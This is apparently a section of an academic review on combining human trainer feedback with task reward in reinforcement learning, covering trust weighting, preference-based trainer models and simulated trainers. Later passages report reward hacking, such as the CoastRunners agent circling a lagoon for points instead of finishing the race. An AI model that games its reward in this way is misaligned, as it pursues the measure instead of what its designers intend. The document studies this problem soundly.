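In their 2012 experiments, Knox and Stone replaced the single weight with one that depends on where the trainer has recently been active. They call the method simultaneous TAMER+RL because the trainer can start and stop at any time while the agent learns from task reward. They wanted the agent to respond quickly to the trainer without abandoning what it had already learned from task reward, but they acknowledge that these aims conflict.

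The part of the agent that sets the weight is called the eligibility module. It describes the current state and action by a list of features f, each between 0 and 1. Every feature has a trace, also between 0 and 1, which is high if the trainer was recently active while that feature was present. The weight is

β = c(e·f) / ‖f‖₁.

Here e is the list of traces, e·f is the sum of each trace times its feature, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. The weight is therefore the maximum weight c times an average of the traces, in which the traces of stronger features count more.

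Suppose there are four features with traces e = (1, 0.5, 0, 0), so the trainer has mostly been active where the first feature is present. In a situation with features (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), the weight is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5)c = 0.9c. In a situation with features (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), it is 0.1 × 0.5 × c = 0.05c. For action biasing in Mountain Car, Knox and Stone set c to 100, which makes these weights 90 and 5.

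At every step while training is switched on, each trace rises in proportion to its feature, up to a limit of 1:

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + a·fᵢ).

Knox and Stone set a to 0.2. If the trainer trains the agent in the less familiar situation, the weight there rises from 0.05c to 0.134c after one step and to 0.89c after ten. The agent therefore relies mainly on its own Q-values at first but soon follows the trainer.

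At every step without training, all the traces shrink by the same factor:

e ← d·e, with d slightly below 1.

If the trainer never returns, the weight approaches zero everywhere and the agent learns from task reward alone. But the traces shrink regardless of which state the agent is in, so feedback about a rarely visited part of the task fades while the agent is elsewhere, and little of it may be left when the agent returns. Shrinking a trace only when the agent returns to similar states would avoid this.

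Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, tested an earlier version of the module. In that version, each piece of feedback immediately raised a trace to the value of its feature, and d was 0.9998, which reduced the trainer's influence to about a tenth over 100 episodes. Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They began after 0, 20 or 60 episodes and stopped ten episodes later, and the agent continued alone until episode 500. There were 20 sessions for each starting time and method.

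Action biasing did significantly better than SARSA(λ) alone at all three starting times, in both cumulative and final performance. But when training began after 60 episodes, the advantage in cumulative performance was less certain once Knox and colleagues corrected for differences in the car's starting positions. Adding predicted feedback to the task reward also helped at first, but within 50 episodes of the end of training, performance collapsed and took about 100 episodes to recover.

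Knox and colleagues blame the collapse on bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate from another. When the agent adds feedback to its reward, each update passes predicted praise back to earlier states, and the effects build up after the trainer has left. At the stated rate of decay, the feedback's weight would still have been about a third of its peak 50 episodes after training, so fading it slowly did not prevent the collapse. Action biasing avoids the problem by keeping predicted feedback out of the updates.

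Action biasing also worked even with bad feedback models. Some of the models would have sent a TAMER agent into an endless loop from certain starting positions. When these models were combined with SARSA(λ), the average reward per episode was between −99 and −103, compared with between −98 and −104 for the other models.

The 2012 study added cart pole and control sharing, but it was much smaller. One of the researchers trained all the agents, and each combination of task, method and starting time had only three runs. In Mountain Car, training lasted for the first 16 episodes, or for 12 episodes after the agent had learned alone for 20. In cart pole, it lasted for the first 12 episodes, or for 8 after the agent had learned alone for 25. Agents did better than SARSA(λ) alone in every condition, and earned almost twice as much reward even in the weakest one, control sharing in cart pole with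 a late start. With so few runs, Knox and Stone could not show that any of these differences were statistically significant.

Training from the start earned more reward over the whole run than training later. Knox and Stone also asked whether an agent that has already learned alone should start from scratch when a trainer arrives. They compared agents that had earlier experience with agents that started from scratch, over runs of equal length counted from the first training episode. The agents with earlier experience did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other, although they had received fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call this conclusive evidence that training helps after some learning alone, but three runs per condition are too few to be conclusive.

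Both studies show that a trainer can help an agent partway through learning. Neither compared different rates of decay, so they don't show how quickly the trainer's influence should fade afterwards.

### Weights that depend on the evidence

The eligibility module accounts for when and where the trainer gave feedback, but not for how good the feedback was. Several methods estimate the feedback's quality and set the weight accordingly.

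In Sridharan's soccer experiment (2011), which Knox and Stone describe, the trainer gets more weight the more often Ĥ and Q rank the same action highest. The weight can change the choice of action only in states where they disagree, because where they agree, adding the two scores leaves the same action on top. Agreement in other states therefore serves as a test of the trainer's reliability.

This test works poorly at the start, when the Q-values are mostly guesses. With three actions, Ĥ and a random guess agree only a third of the time, so a good trainer gets little weight when the agent needs help most. As the Q-values improve, they agree with a good trainer more often and the trainer's weight rises, whereas annealing would lower it. As with the reliability estimates in policy shaping, a trainer who is usually right also gets a high weight in the few states where the trainer is wrong.

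Judah and colleagues (2010) had people label an agent's actions as good or bad between periods of practice, and used a method that automatically determined how much the labels should count. The results were mixed, and some participants found the system frustrating. Judah and colleagues expected a more interactive version to work better.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, judge the extra signal directly by its effect on the task reward. Each state and action has its own weight z(s,a), which a neural network learns. The agent receives

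r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)·f(s,a),

where r is the task reward and f is the extra reward. Learning takes place on two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy using r̃. At the upper level, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the true task reward r.

If the trainer mistakenly prefers the ten-step route on the left to the six-step route on the right, any change that makes the agent go left less often increases its return under the task reward. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight on praise for going left and raises the weight on praise for going right. It can make the weight for going left negative, which turns the trainer's mistaken praise into a penalty.

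To do this, the algorithm must estimate how a small change in the weights would change the policy. Hu and colleagues describe three methods. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that the algorithm can calculate their effect directly. The second calculates how different weights would have changed the latest policy update. The third also tracks the weights' effects through all earlier updates.

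Hu and colleagues tested the algorithms in cart pole and in tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They report that the algorithms used helpful extra rewards, ignored unhelpful ones, and in some tests turned harmful rewards into helpful ones. All of these rewards came from rules written in advance. A live trainer's ratings may change during the run, so a weight that suited early feedback may not suit later feedback.

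The approach also needs task reward to learn the weights. If the agent has never reached the goal and all its actions seem equally good under the task reward, the upper level has no basis for choosing one weight over another. The weights then stay near their starting values, so the trainer's influence at this stage still depends on the designer's guess at those values.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes several later methods that also use the task reward to correct the extra signal. Gupta and colleagues (2023) adjust the whole reward function instead of only its weights. Mguni and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as a game between one player that shapes the reward and another that learns the policy, and prove that learning converges under certain assumptions. Ma and colleagues (2024) train a second agent to produce extra rewards that help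 the main agent earn more task reward. Wang and colleagues (2025) use a teacher program that changes the weights as the agent becomes more capable. They report that this worked better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a real vehicle.

These methods take a lot of computation because they add an extra level of learning. When they evaluate a signal by comparing separate training runs, chance differences between the runs can also make the evaluation wrong. As of August 2026, none of the additive methods in that review both adjusted the signal according to measured task performance and provably left the best policy unchanged.

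The review includes a method from Marom and Rosman (2018) that reduces the influence of advice as evidence accumulates. The agent starts with a belief about the rewards, and observations gradually outweigh it. Marom and Rosman prove that, under suitable conditions, a Q-learning agent using the method still learns the best policy for the original task. However, if the initial belief is wrong, the agent may need a long time to overcome it.

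### Pref-GUIDE: a stand-in that stays

All these methods let the trainer's influence shrink when it is no longer useful. In GUIDE, by Zhang and colleagues, a model of the trainer instead continues to give feedback at full strength after the person leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) keeps this arrangement and tries to improve the trainer model.

GUIDE's model learns to predict the trainer's exact ratings, which works only if similar behavior gets similar ratings throughout the session. *Pref-GUIDE* checked this with the ratings from GUIDE's 50 trainers. It used an image-recognition network to compare short clips of the agents' behavior and plotted similar clips close together. Neighboring clips often had very different ratings. The pattern was clear in the two maze tasks and weaker in Bowling. For one trainer, *Pref-GUIDE* also matched each of eight clips per task with the most similar clip from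 at least 100 time steps away. The paired clips looked nearly identical, yet their ratings differed widely.

The researchers attribute the inconsistent ratings to trainers praising an agent for exploring early on but later expecting it to head for the goal. The plots show the inconsistency, but they don't show that the trainers' standards rose, because ratings that varied at random would look similar. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment is better evidence that trainers grade an agent against its earlier behavior.

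If standards do rise, a model that predicts exact ratings can learn the reverse of what the trainer prefers. In this made-up example, the trainer always rates exploring 0.3 higher than standing still but becomes stricter during the session. The agent mostly stands still early on and mostly explores later:

| Behavior | Early rating | Late rating | Share of its ratings that are early | Average rating |
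|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | +0.6 | −0.2 | 10% | −0.12 |
| Standing still | +0.3 | −0.5 | 90% | +0.22 |

A model that learns the averages concludes that standing still is better.

*Pref-GUIDE* avoids this by comparing only ratings that the trainer gave at nearly the same time. It compares every pair among ten consecutive clips, which together cover five seconds and give 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, but if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale's range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the pair counts as a tie.

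The window then moves forward by one clip. Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 ratings, which yield nearly 10,800 different pairs. A neural network learns a reward for each clip such that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, this probability is about 73%. For a tie, the network learns to give both clips the same reward.

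This individual version learns from one trainer. A second version uses voting to reduce the effect of careless or unusual trainers. The researchers train a separate model for each of the 50 people, and all 50 models vote on each pair of clips. If 30 models rate A higher, 10 rate B higher and 10 rate them equally, the pair gets a label of (30 + 5)/50 = 0.7. A final model learns from these labels and provides the feedback for the rest of the run.

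### Results after the trainers left

The agents started from copies saved when GUIDE's trainers stopped, after five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes in the mazes. They then trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the mazes. GUIDE and both versions of *Pref-GUIDE* used the same saved agents, so any difference between them came from the model that replaced the trainer. Each experiment used five random seeds.

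| Comparison | 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores | All 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual version and GUIDE | Individual version ahead in all three tasks | Individual version slightly behind in Find Treasure |
| Voting version and GUIDE | Voting ahead in all three tasks | Voting ahead in all three tasks |
| Voting version and the hand-made dense reward | Voting ahead in both mazes | Voting ahead in both mazes |

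The individual version needs good feedback because comparing ratings cannot correct for a trainer whose attention lapses from one second to the next. With ratings from the 15 best scorers, removing either the five-second window or the ties lowered its performance. The window result supports the idea that ratings close together in time are more consistent, although removing the window also changes which clips the model compares.

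Voting did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the 15 best scorers. The models that voted had learned from all 50 people, whose feedback in the mazes took more than eight hours in total, while GUIDE's model learned from one person's ten minutes. It is therefore fairer to compare voting with one model trained on everyone's feedback at once. That model did well in Bowling but fell behind voting in both mazes, so the benefit of voting there came from more than the amount of data. Voting also worked less well when it ignored the margin by which a clip won.

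The voting version beat the hand-made reward, which shows that human feedback can remain useful for at least 50 minutes after the trainers leave. The result also shows that the hand-made reward was not the upper bound GUIDE's designers had assumed.

### Whether a permanent stand-in brings back the plateau

How far these agents can improve after the trainer leaves depends partly on whether they still receive the task reward. In GUIDE, the model replaces only the human part of the reward, which suggests that the agent continues to receive the task reward. *Pref-GUIDE* describes combining ratings with task reward while the trainer is present, but says only that the learned model guides the agent afterward. If the agent no longer receives the task reward, nothing can correct the model's mistakes. If it does, the model's feedback still counts at full strength, so the policy that maximizes the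 sum of the two may never become the best policy for the task.

Learning from preferences adds another risk because the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change what the agent should do in a task that ends. In Find Treasure, the agent loses 1 point per step. If the model's feedback averaged +2 per step, the agent would gain a point for every step it waited and would do best to pick up the treasure just before time ran out. GUIDE's ratings could not exceed +1, but learning from preferences does not impose that limit. The good results in the mazes suggest that the problem was not serious there.

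A fixed model also becomes less reliable as the agent improves. It learned from the behavior of agents that had trained for at most ten minutes, and 50 minutes later the agent may be doing things that no trainer ever rated. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same danger in other systems that learn rewards from human preferences, where the agent finds behavior that the model rates highly but people would not. The model also can't raise its standard as the agent improves, as a trainer who was still present could.

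A permanent stand-in for the trainer can therefore bring back the plateau in principle, but the published runs are too short to show whether it does. In the mazes, the whole run lasted only six times as long as the human training. In the Tetris experiments, TAMER agents reached their peak in three games, so a comparison of the same proportion would have ended after 18 games, long before the genetic algorithm or the cross-entropy method had learned anything.

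A better test would start three copies of the same agent at the moment the trainer leaves. One would keep the model's feedback at full strength, one would gradually fade it out, and one would continue with task reward alone. All three would run until the copy with task reward alone stopped improving, which took days for published Bowling agents. The experimenters should measure total task reward as well as success rate, because an agent can find the treasure every time and still take too long. If the copy with full-strength feedback levelled off below the others, the experimenters could switch its model off. A rise in performance after that would show that the model had been limiting the agent's performance.

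## Whether results with simulated trainers hold for real people

Tests that run until an agent stops improving need far more feedback than people are willing to give. When Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with other methods, they ran 150,000 episodes for each setting, which was feasible only because the trainer was a program. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) adds that people who take part repeatedly learn how the agent behaves, which biases the results.

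### How to build a simulated trainer

A simulated trainer needs a source of correct judgements. Researchers often first train an agent on task reward until it performs well. The simulated trainer then gives the learner positive feedback for choosing the action that this agent would have taken. Other simulated trainers give positive feedback for any move toward the goal, or turn the task reward for a whole episode into a rating.

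The program then withholds or reverses some of these judgements at random. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) controls this with an accuracy score and an availability score, which is the probability that the trainer responds at any given opportunity. For evaluative feedback, the procedure looks like this:

```
feedback on action a in state s:
    with probability 1 − availability:  none
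    otherwise:
        h ← +1 if a is correct in s, −1 if not
        with probability accuracy:      give h
        otherwise:                      give −h
```

*A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) compares "optimistic" simulated trainers, which are always right and always respond, with "realistic" ones, whose accuracy and response rate come from a trial with people. But matching people's averages does not make the simulated trainers err or fail to respond in the same situations as a person would.

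People choose when to give feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 44 people sort crates in a virtual workshop while a robot delivered and collected them. The participants pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance. One group answered a prompt after every third crate the robot took away, and the other gave feedback whenever they wanted. The prompted group gave more feedback, an average of 9.2 answers against 5.2, but 93% of it was positive, compared with 78% in the other group. Volunteered feedback also matched much more closely what people later said about how safe they had felt. A simulated trainer that responds at random times is more like the prompted group, because its silences carry no information. However, the robot did not learn from the feedback,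 so the experiment cannot show how much this matters for training.

People also tend to give less feedback as training goes on, as the Tetris trainers did. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), a TAMER study with 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, describes related work in which Knox and colleagues made the agent behave worse whenever feedback became rarer. The trainers then gave more feedback, but the agents performed worse.

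A fixed availability score leaves this out. The procedure also omits reaction time and the changing standards suggested by MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment and the ratings in *Pref-GUIDE*. More elaborate simulations can also be inaccurate. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users of AI assistants with real ones in a cooking simulator. The simulated users reproduced most differences between types of people but spoke to the assistant much more often than the real participants did. A simulated trainer that gave feedback too often would overstate how well any method that needs plentiful feedback works.

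### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Random errors are probably the most misleading simplification. Suppose two trainers are each wrong 20% of the time. One makes errors at random, while the other is always wrong in the same fifth of the states and always right elsewhere. If the agent goes by the majority of the labels for each action, it ends up with these shares of wrong judgements:

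| Labels per action | Random errors | Same errors every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 20% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 20% |

*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning from feedback with up to 40% noise. If that noise is random, most labels for each action are still correct, so the result is less reassuring about real trainers than the 40% figure suggests.

Real people's errors probably repeat. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the example of a person who does not know how far a robot arm's joints can bend, and whose feedback is therefore wrong near the limits and right elsewhere. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action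 Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Scherf, Turan and Koert object that most methods for handling inaccurate advice calculate trust without regard to the state.

### Real teachers in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers from their campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes, practised on one video, and then judged two five-minute videos of recorded games by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused after every action, so there was little doubt about which action the volunteer was judging. A simulated trainer rated the same actions, marking each one correct if it matched one particular policy that always won and bad if it did not. It gave no feedback on situations it had never encountered.

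Q-learning agents then played 1,000 games with the labels from each trainer, using policy shaping with C = 0.7. The table gives the average score over those games. The last two rows come from a later stage, when the researchers told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval and the other half that it would take silence as criticism.

| Trainer | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
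| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means criticism | 459 | 410 |

People who had been told nothing about silence beat the simulated trainer by 18 points on one board and 41 on the other. The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if 30 runs with the same person's labels were 30 independent results. Counting each of the 26 people as a single result would widen the margins to at most about 6 and 22 points, which is still less than the differences in score.

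The simulated trainer did worse because it was programmed with only one way to win and gave negative feedback on actions that belonged to other winning strategies, while people could approve of several. In the original tests of Advise, Griffith and colleagues had changed the rewards so that each state had a single best action, which hid this problem. A program that approved of every winning action might well have beaten the volunteers, so the result doesn't prove that people are better trainers. It is a reason to be careful about how researchers build simulated ones.

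Cederborg and colleagues also used a version of the formula suited to people with several strategies in mind. It separately estimates the probability that each action is good, as C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ]. Suppose a person approves of one action ten times and another twice, perhaps only because the first came up more often. With C = 0.7, the original Advise formula favors the first action by about 880 to 1. The separate version gives the actions a 99.98% and an 84% probability of being good, so the agent can still explore both.

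The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Counting silence as approval improved the agents' performance, even with labels from people who believed that silence would count as criticism. However, telling half of the volunteers that silence would count as approval lowered the scores to about the simulated trainer's level. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the drop, since the other half watched the same videos at the same stage and did almost as well as before.

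The advantage of reading silence as approval may be specific to these videos. The researchers played the recorded games themselves, so the actions were better than random. Labelling every action in the videos "good" worked significantly better than labelling every one "bad", even without any human judgement. A beginner agent's actions would be worse, so silence about them would be weaker evidence of approval.

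Q-learning always finds a best policy on these boards, so the study measures how fast agents learn, not their final performance. It also avoids the difficulties of live training, because people judged recordings that could not change in response to their feedback.

### Using the task reward to find wrong feedback

If a trainer is wrong in particular states, an agent with a correct task reward can try to find out which ones. The algorithm by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, called REPaIR, stores the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent took a given action in a given state. It then calculates how far to trust praise for that action:

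t = (R_best − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Here R_best is the stored total for the action, and R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest totals stored for any action. Trust in criticism is 1 − t. The agent keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with trust near zero, and discards the rest.

Suppose a trainer praises the ten-step route and criticizes the six-step one, the agent has tried both, and the lowest stored total is −100. The agent's trust in the praise is 90/94, or about 0.96, so it keeps the praise. Its trust in the criticism is 0, so it turns the criticism into praise. The agent now treats both routes as praised and can use the task reward to choose between them.

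The correction works only if the agent has already taken the better route in a good episode. If a good action has appeared only in the worst episodes so far, REPaIR reverses correct praise for it when the agent most needs guidance. In a game of chance, one lucky win could also make a bad action look good from then on.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which the agent had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. A simulated trainer was right in a chosen share of the states and wrong in the others. For each of three methods, they compared a REPaIR agent with ten different settings of an agent that used the feedback unfiltered. Each setting had a different level of trust in the trainer. The table shows how many settings did significantly worse than REPaIR and how many did significantly better:

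| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 2 better | 5 worse, 4 better |
| 20% | 7 worse, 2 better | 7 worse, 1 better | 6 worse, 0 better |
| 40% | 8 worse, 0 better | 10 worse, 0 better | 10 worse, 0 better |
| 60% | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 4 better | 5 worse, 3 better |
| 80% | 0 worse, 4 better | 3 worse, 3 better | 5 worse, 2 better |
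| 100% | 3 worse, 5 better | 1 worse, 6 better | 6 worse, 3 better |

REPaIR helped most when the trainer was wrong in most states. When the trainer was right in 60% or 80% of states, control sharing and action biasing did not clearly perform better with REPaIR than with an arbitrary trust setting. The researchers report that REPaIR matched or improved performance at 83% to 100% of the feedback levels, but that range includes ties.

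Bad feedback could also do harm for an unusually long time in this test. The weights for control sharing and action biasing fell by only 0.01% per episode, so after 100 episodes they were still at 99% of their starting values. At Knox and Stone's rate of 2% per episode, they would have fallen to 13%, and the unfiltered agents might have recovered from a bad trainer on their own.

None of the feedback in Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' tests of REPaIR came from people. When a real robot arm had to grasp a cup, a camera system supplied the feedback. The arm completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in 25% of positions, so the feedback errors depended on the state. REPaIR scored 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with high trust and 1,027 with low trust, but with five runs each the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

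Related methods for larger tasks also need testing with people. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) reports simulation results for a neural network that learns from noisy feedback which actions are best. *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Sheidlower, Short and Moore) uses simple programs as teachers for simulated robots.

### A small gap between people and programs

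Some recent evidence is more favorable to simulation. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trained agents on ratings of short clips of robot behavior. Their method, R4, learns a reward function that ranks the clips in the same order as the ratings, then trains an agent to maximize that reward. The simulated trainer rated each clip by its total task reward.

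Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The raters chose their own scales, with between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar task reward. Even so, agents trained on their ratings in Reacher, the only task for which the paper shows this comparison, did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

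A mathematical analysis also shows why R4 can tolerate inconsistent ratings. R4 fits the average rating for each clip, so it can still learn the right order unless the errors make a worse clip look better on average, as a rater's consistent mistake would.

The study made such mistakes less likely by explaining which behavior was good and which was bad, and by letting people replay clips or skip those they were unsure about. Seven of the eight people had a background in computing or AI. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good performance. In Reacher, agents trained on people's ratings finished with an average task reward of about −28 per episode, while the clips in the dataset averaged about −13. If the two figures are comparable, the agents did worse than the behavior people had rated.

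R4 uses no task reward for learning, so the result cannot show whether task reward would correct people's errors or whether those errors would hold back an agent that learned from both human feedback and task reward.

### Which results rest on real trainers

Studies with people are often small and rarely check whether the feedback is correct. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed human feedback in human-robot collaboration and found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. They list ten with fewer than 25 participants and five larger ones. Eight studies counted how much feedback people gave, but only two measured whether it was correct and one examined its timing. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research on learning from preferences from 2012 to 2024, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested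 with people other than the researchers.

The main claims about combining human feedback with task reward therefore have uneven support:

| Claim | Evidence from real trainers |
|---|---|
| Feedback speeds up learning from task reward | Good: several studies, including GUIDE's 50 trainers and the 26 Pac-Man volunteers |
| Steering actions works better than adding feedback to the reward | Limited: three trainers in Knox and Stone's comparisons, and Yu and colleagues' ten volunteers in one of two tasks |
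| Feedback raises final performance | Weak: a few trainers on simple tasks, some of them researchers |
| Policy shaping works better than other combinations | Untested in the Pac-Man study, which used people's labels only for policy shaping |
| An agent can detect and correct a trainer's mistakes | Very weak: mixed results for Judah and colleagues' automatic weighting, and no human trainers in the tests of REPaIR |

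The most useful missing measurement is how often people repeat a mistake. Suppose trainers misjudge 20% of actions. If the errors are random, a trainer who has misjudged an action once will misjudge it again 20% of the time. If trainers repeat the mistake 60% of the time instead, one explanation is that they are always wrong in about 11% of states and make random errors 10% of the time in the rest. In that case, more feedback would average out the random errors but still leave the agent with bad advice in that 11% of states.

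To test whether results with simulated trainers hold for real people, researchers could have people train agents live on a task whose best actions are known, repeating the same situations later in the session. One group of agents would then learn from the recorded human feedback, and another from a program that gives feedback as often and as accurately as the people did. Both groups would also learn from task reward until they stopped improving. A difference in final performance would show how much results with the usual simulated trainer differ from results with real people.

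Existing data may be enough for a first estimate of how often each person repeats a mistake. Cederborg and colleagues had their volunteers judge the same actions twice, mirroring the videos the second time so that they would look new. Researchers could compare the two sets of labels, although the instructions about silence changed in between.

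## Whether the task reward should have the last word

Calling a trainer's judgement a mistake assumes a standard of what is right. In nearly every experiment described so far, that standard is the task reward. An agent counts as having escaped the plateau only if it earns more task reward than it could by following its trainer, so whenever the trainer's judgement conflicts with the reward, the trainer is wrong by definition.

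Suppose a trainer prefers a ten-step route to a six-step one when the task reward is −1 per step. So far this preference has counted as an error. But if the agent is a robot and the shorter route crosses a flower bed, the trainer is right and the reward function leaves something out. The agent receives the same task reward and feedback in both cases, so a method that overcomes the error in the first will also override the correct judgement in the second.

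Knox and Stone assumed a predefined performance measure so that they could evaluate their experiments. They did not claim that a reward function is always available or needed, and they expected feedback to help where no predefined performance measure exists, as when someone trains a service robot.

### Tasks where the reward states the aim

In many of the tasks researchers have used, the task reward should take priority over human feedback. In cart pole and Mountain Car, it measures how long the pole stays up or how quickly the car reaches the top, which is all anyone wants from the agent. Feedback only speeds up learning, so researchers can fade it out without losing anything once the agent can manage alone.

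A reward that measures only the result leaves the agent free to find methods its trainer would never have thought of, as the best Tetris programs probably did. Zhang and colleagues kept the environment's reward in GUIDE partly because this reward directs the agent toward the intended target.

Replacing the task reward with a learned model of human judgement is risky. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that its return falls far below the best possible. The main cause is that the agent's behavior drifts away from the model's training data, which is also a risk when a model permanently replaces the trainer.

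### The boat that never finished

The best-known case against trusting a written reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would still reflect finishing the race.

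The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the circling. Whether the effect would have lasted depends on the method. Suppose finishing is worth 100 points and circling 120, and the feedback model predicts +1 for staying on course and −1 for steering into the lagoon. Under action biasing, the boat stays on course as long as β is greater than 10. If β starts at 100 and falls by 2% per episode, it drops below 10 after 114 episodes, and an agent with accurate Q-values then steers into the lagoon.

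Other methods would also lose or reverse the trainer's correction:

| Method | Effect on the trainer's objection to circling |
|---|---|
| Control sharing with a fading probability | The objection loses its influence on schedule |
| Policy shaping with Advise | Evidence from the score eventually outweighs it, unless the trainer keeps objecting |
| Potential-based conversion | It can slow the discovery of the lagoon but cannot make finishing the best policy |
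| Weights learned from task reward, as in Hu and colleagues | It gets less weight, or even a negative weight |
| REPaIR | Criticism of the highest-scoring behavior turns into praise |
| Feedback added at a constant weight | It lasts, and prevents circling if the weight is high enough |

The better a method is at correcting a mistaken trainer, the more reliably it discards a valid objection when the reward is at fault.

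DeepMind (2020) instead treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. On this view, the real task reward is for finishing quickly, and nothing is wrong with it. But the agent receives a single score, which the researchers had assumed represented the goal. Only someone who already knows the intended goal can separate that score into a task reward and a shaping reward.

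### How often people write the wrong reward

One game could be an exception. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for similar problems in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Knox and Stone had earlier called MDP reward flawless by definition, and both worked on this paper about the mistakes people make in designing it.

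For nine of the reward functions, the total reward could be calculated for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

A second test measures how much crash risk a reward function allows. Suppose a successful 10-kilometer drive earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns −400. Four successful drives and one crash then add up to zero, the same as staying parked. Driving therefore earns more than staying parked whenever the car averages more than 45 kilometers per crash. To raise that threshold to a million kilometers, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

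By this test, even the strictest of the nine functions allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. However, one of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

With a high penalty, a car that still drives badly might learn never to move, which gives designers a reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. Designers could use human feedback to train that starting policy.

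Expertise does not prevent such errors. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

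For 53% of the participants, the best policy under their reward did not solve the task in every layout of the grid. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible by itself. The agent earns a small reward at the water at nearly every step, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

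In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of participants said they judged how good each state was by itself, with little thought about how the rewards would add up. Knox and Stone had found the same habit in non-expert trainers, whose praise could keep an agent circling. A written reward can therefore contain the same kind of human error as feedback.

A defender of task reward could reply that the experts in the grid world replaced a good measure, the number of steps without hunger, with hints about how to avoid hunger. 97% of them did this, although the available algorithms could learn from the simple measure. Many of the reward functions for driving also contained hints, such as a reward for staying near the center of the lane.

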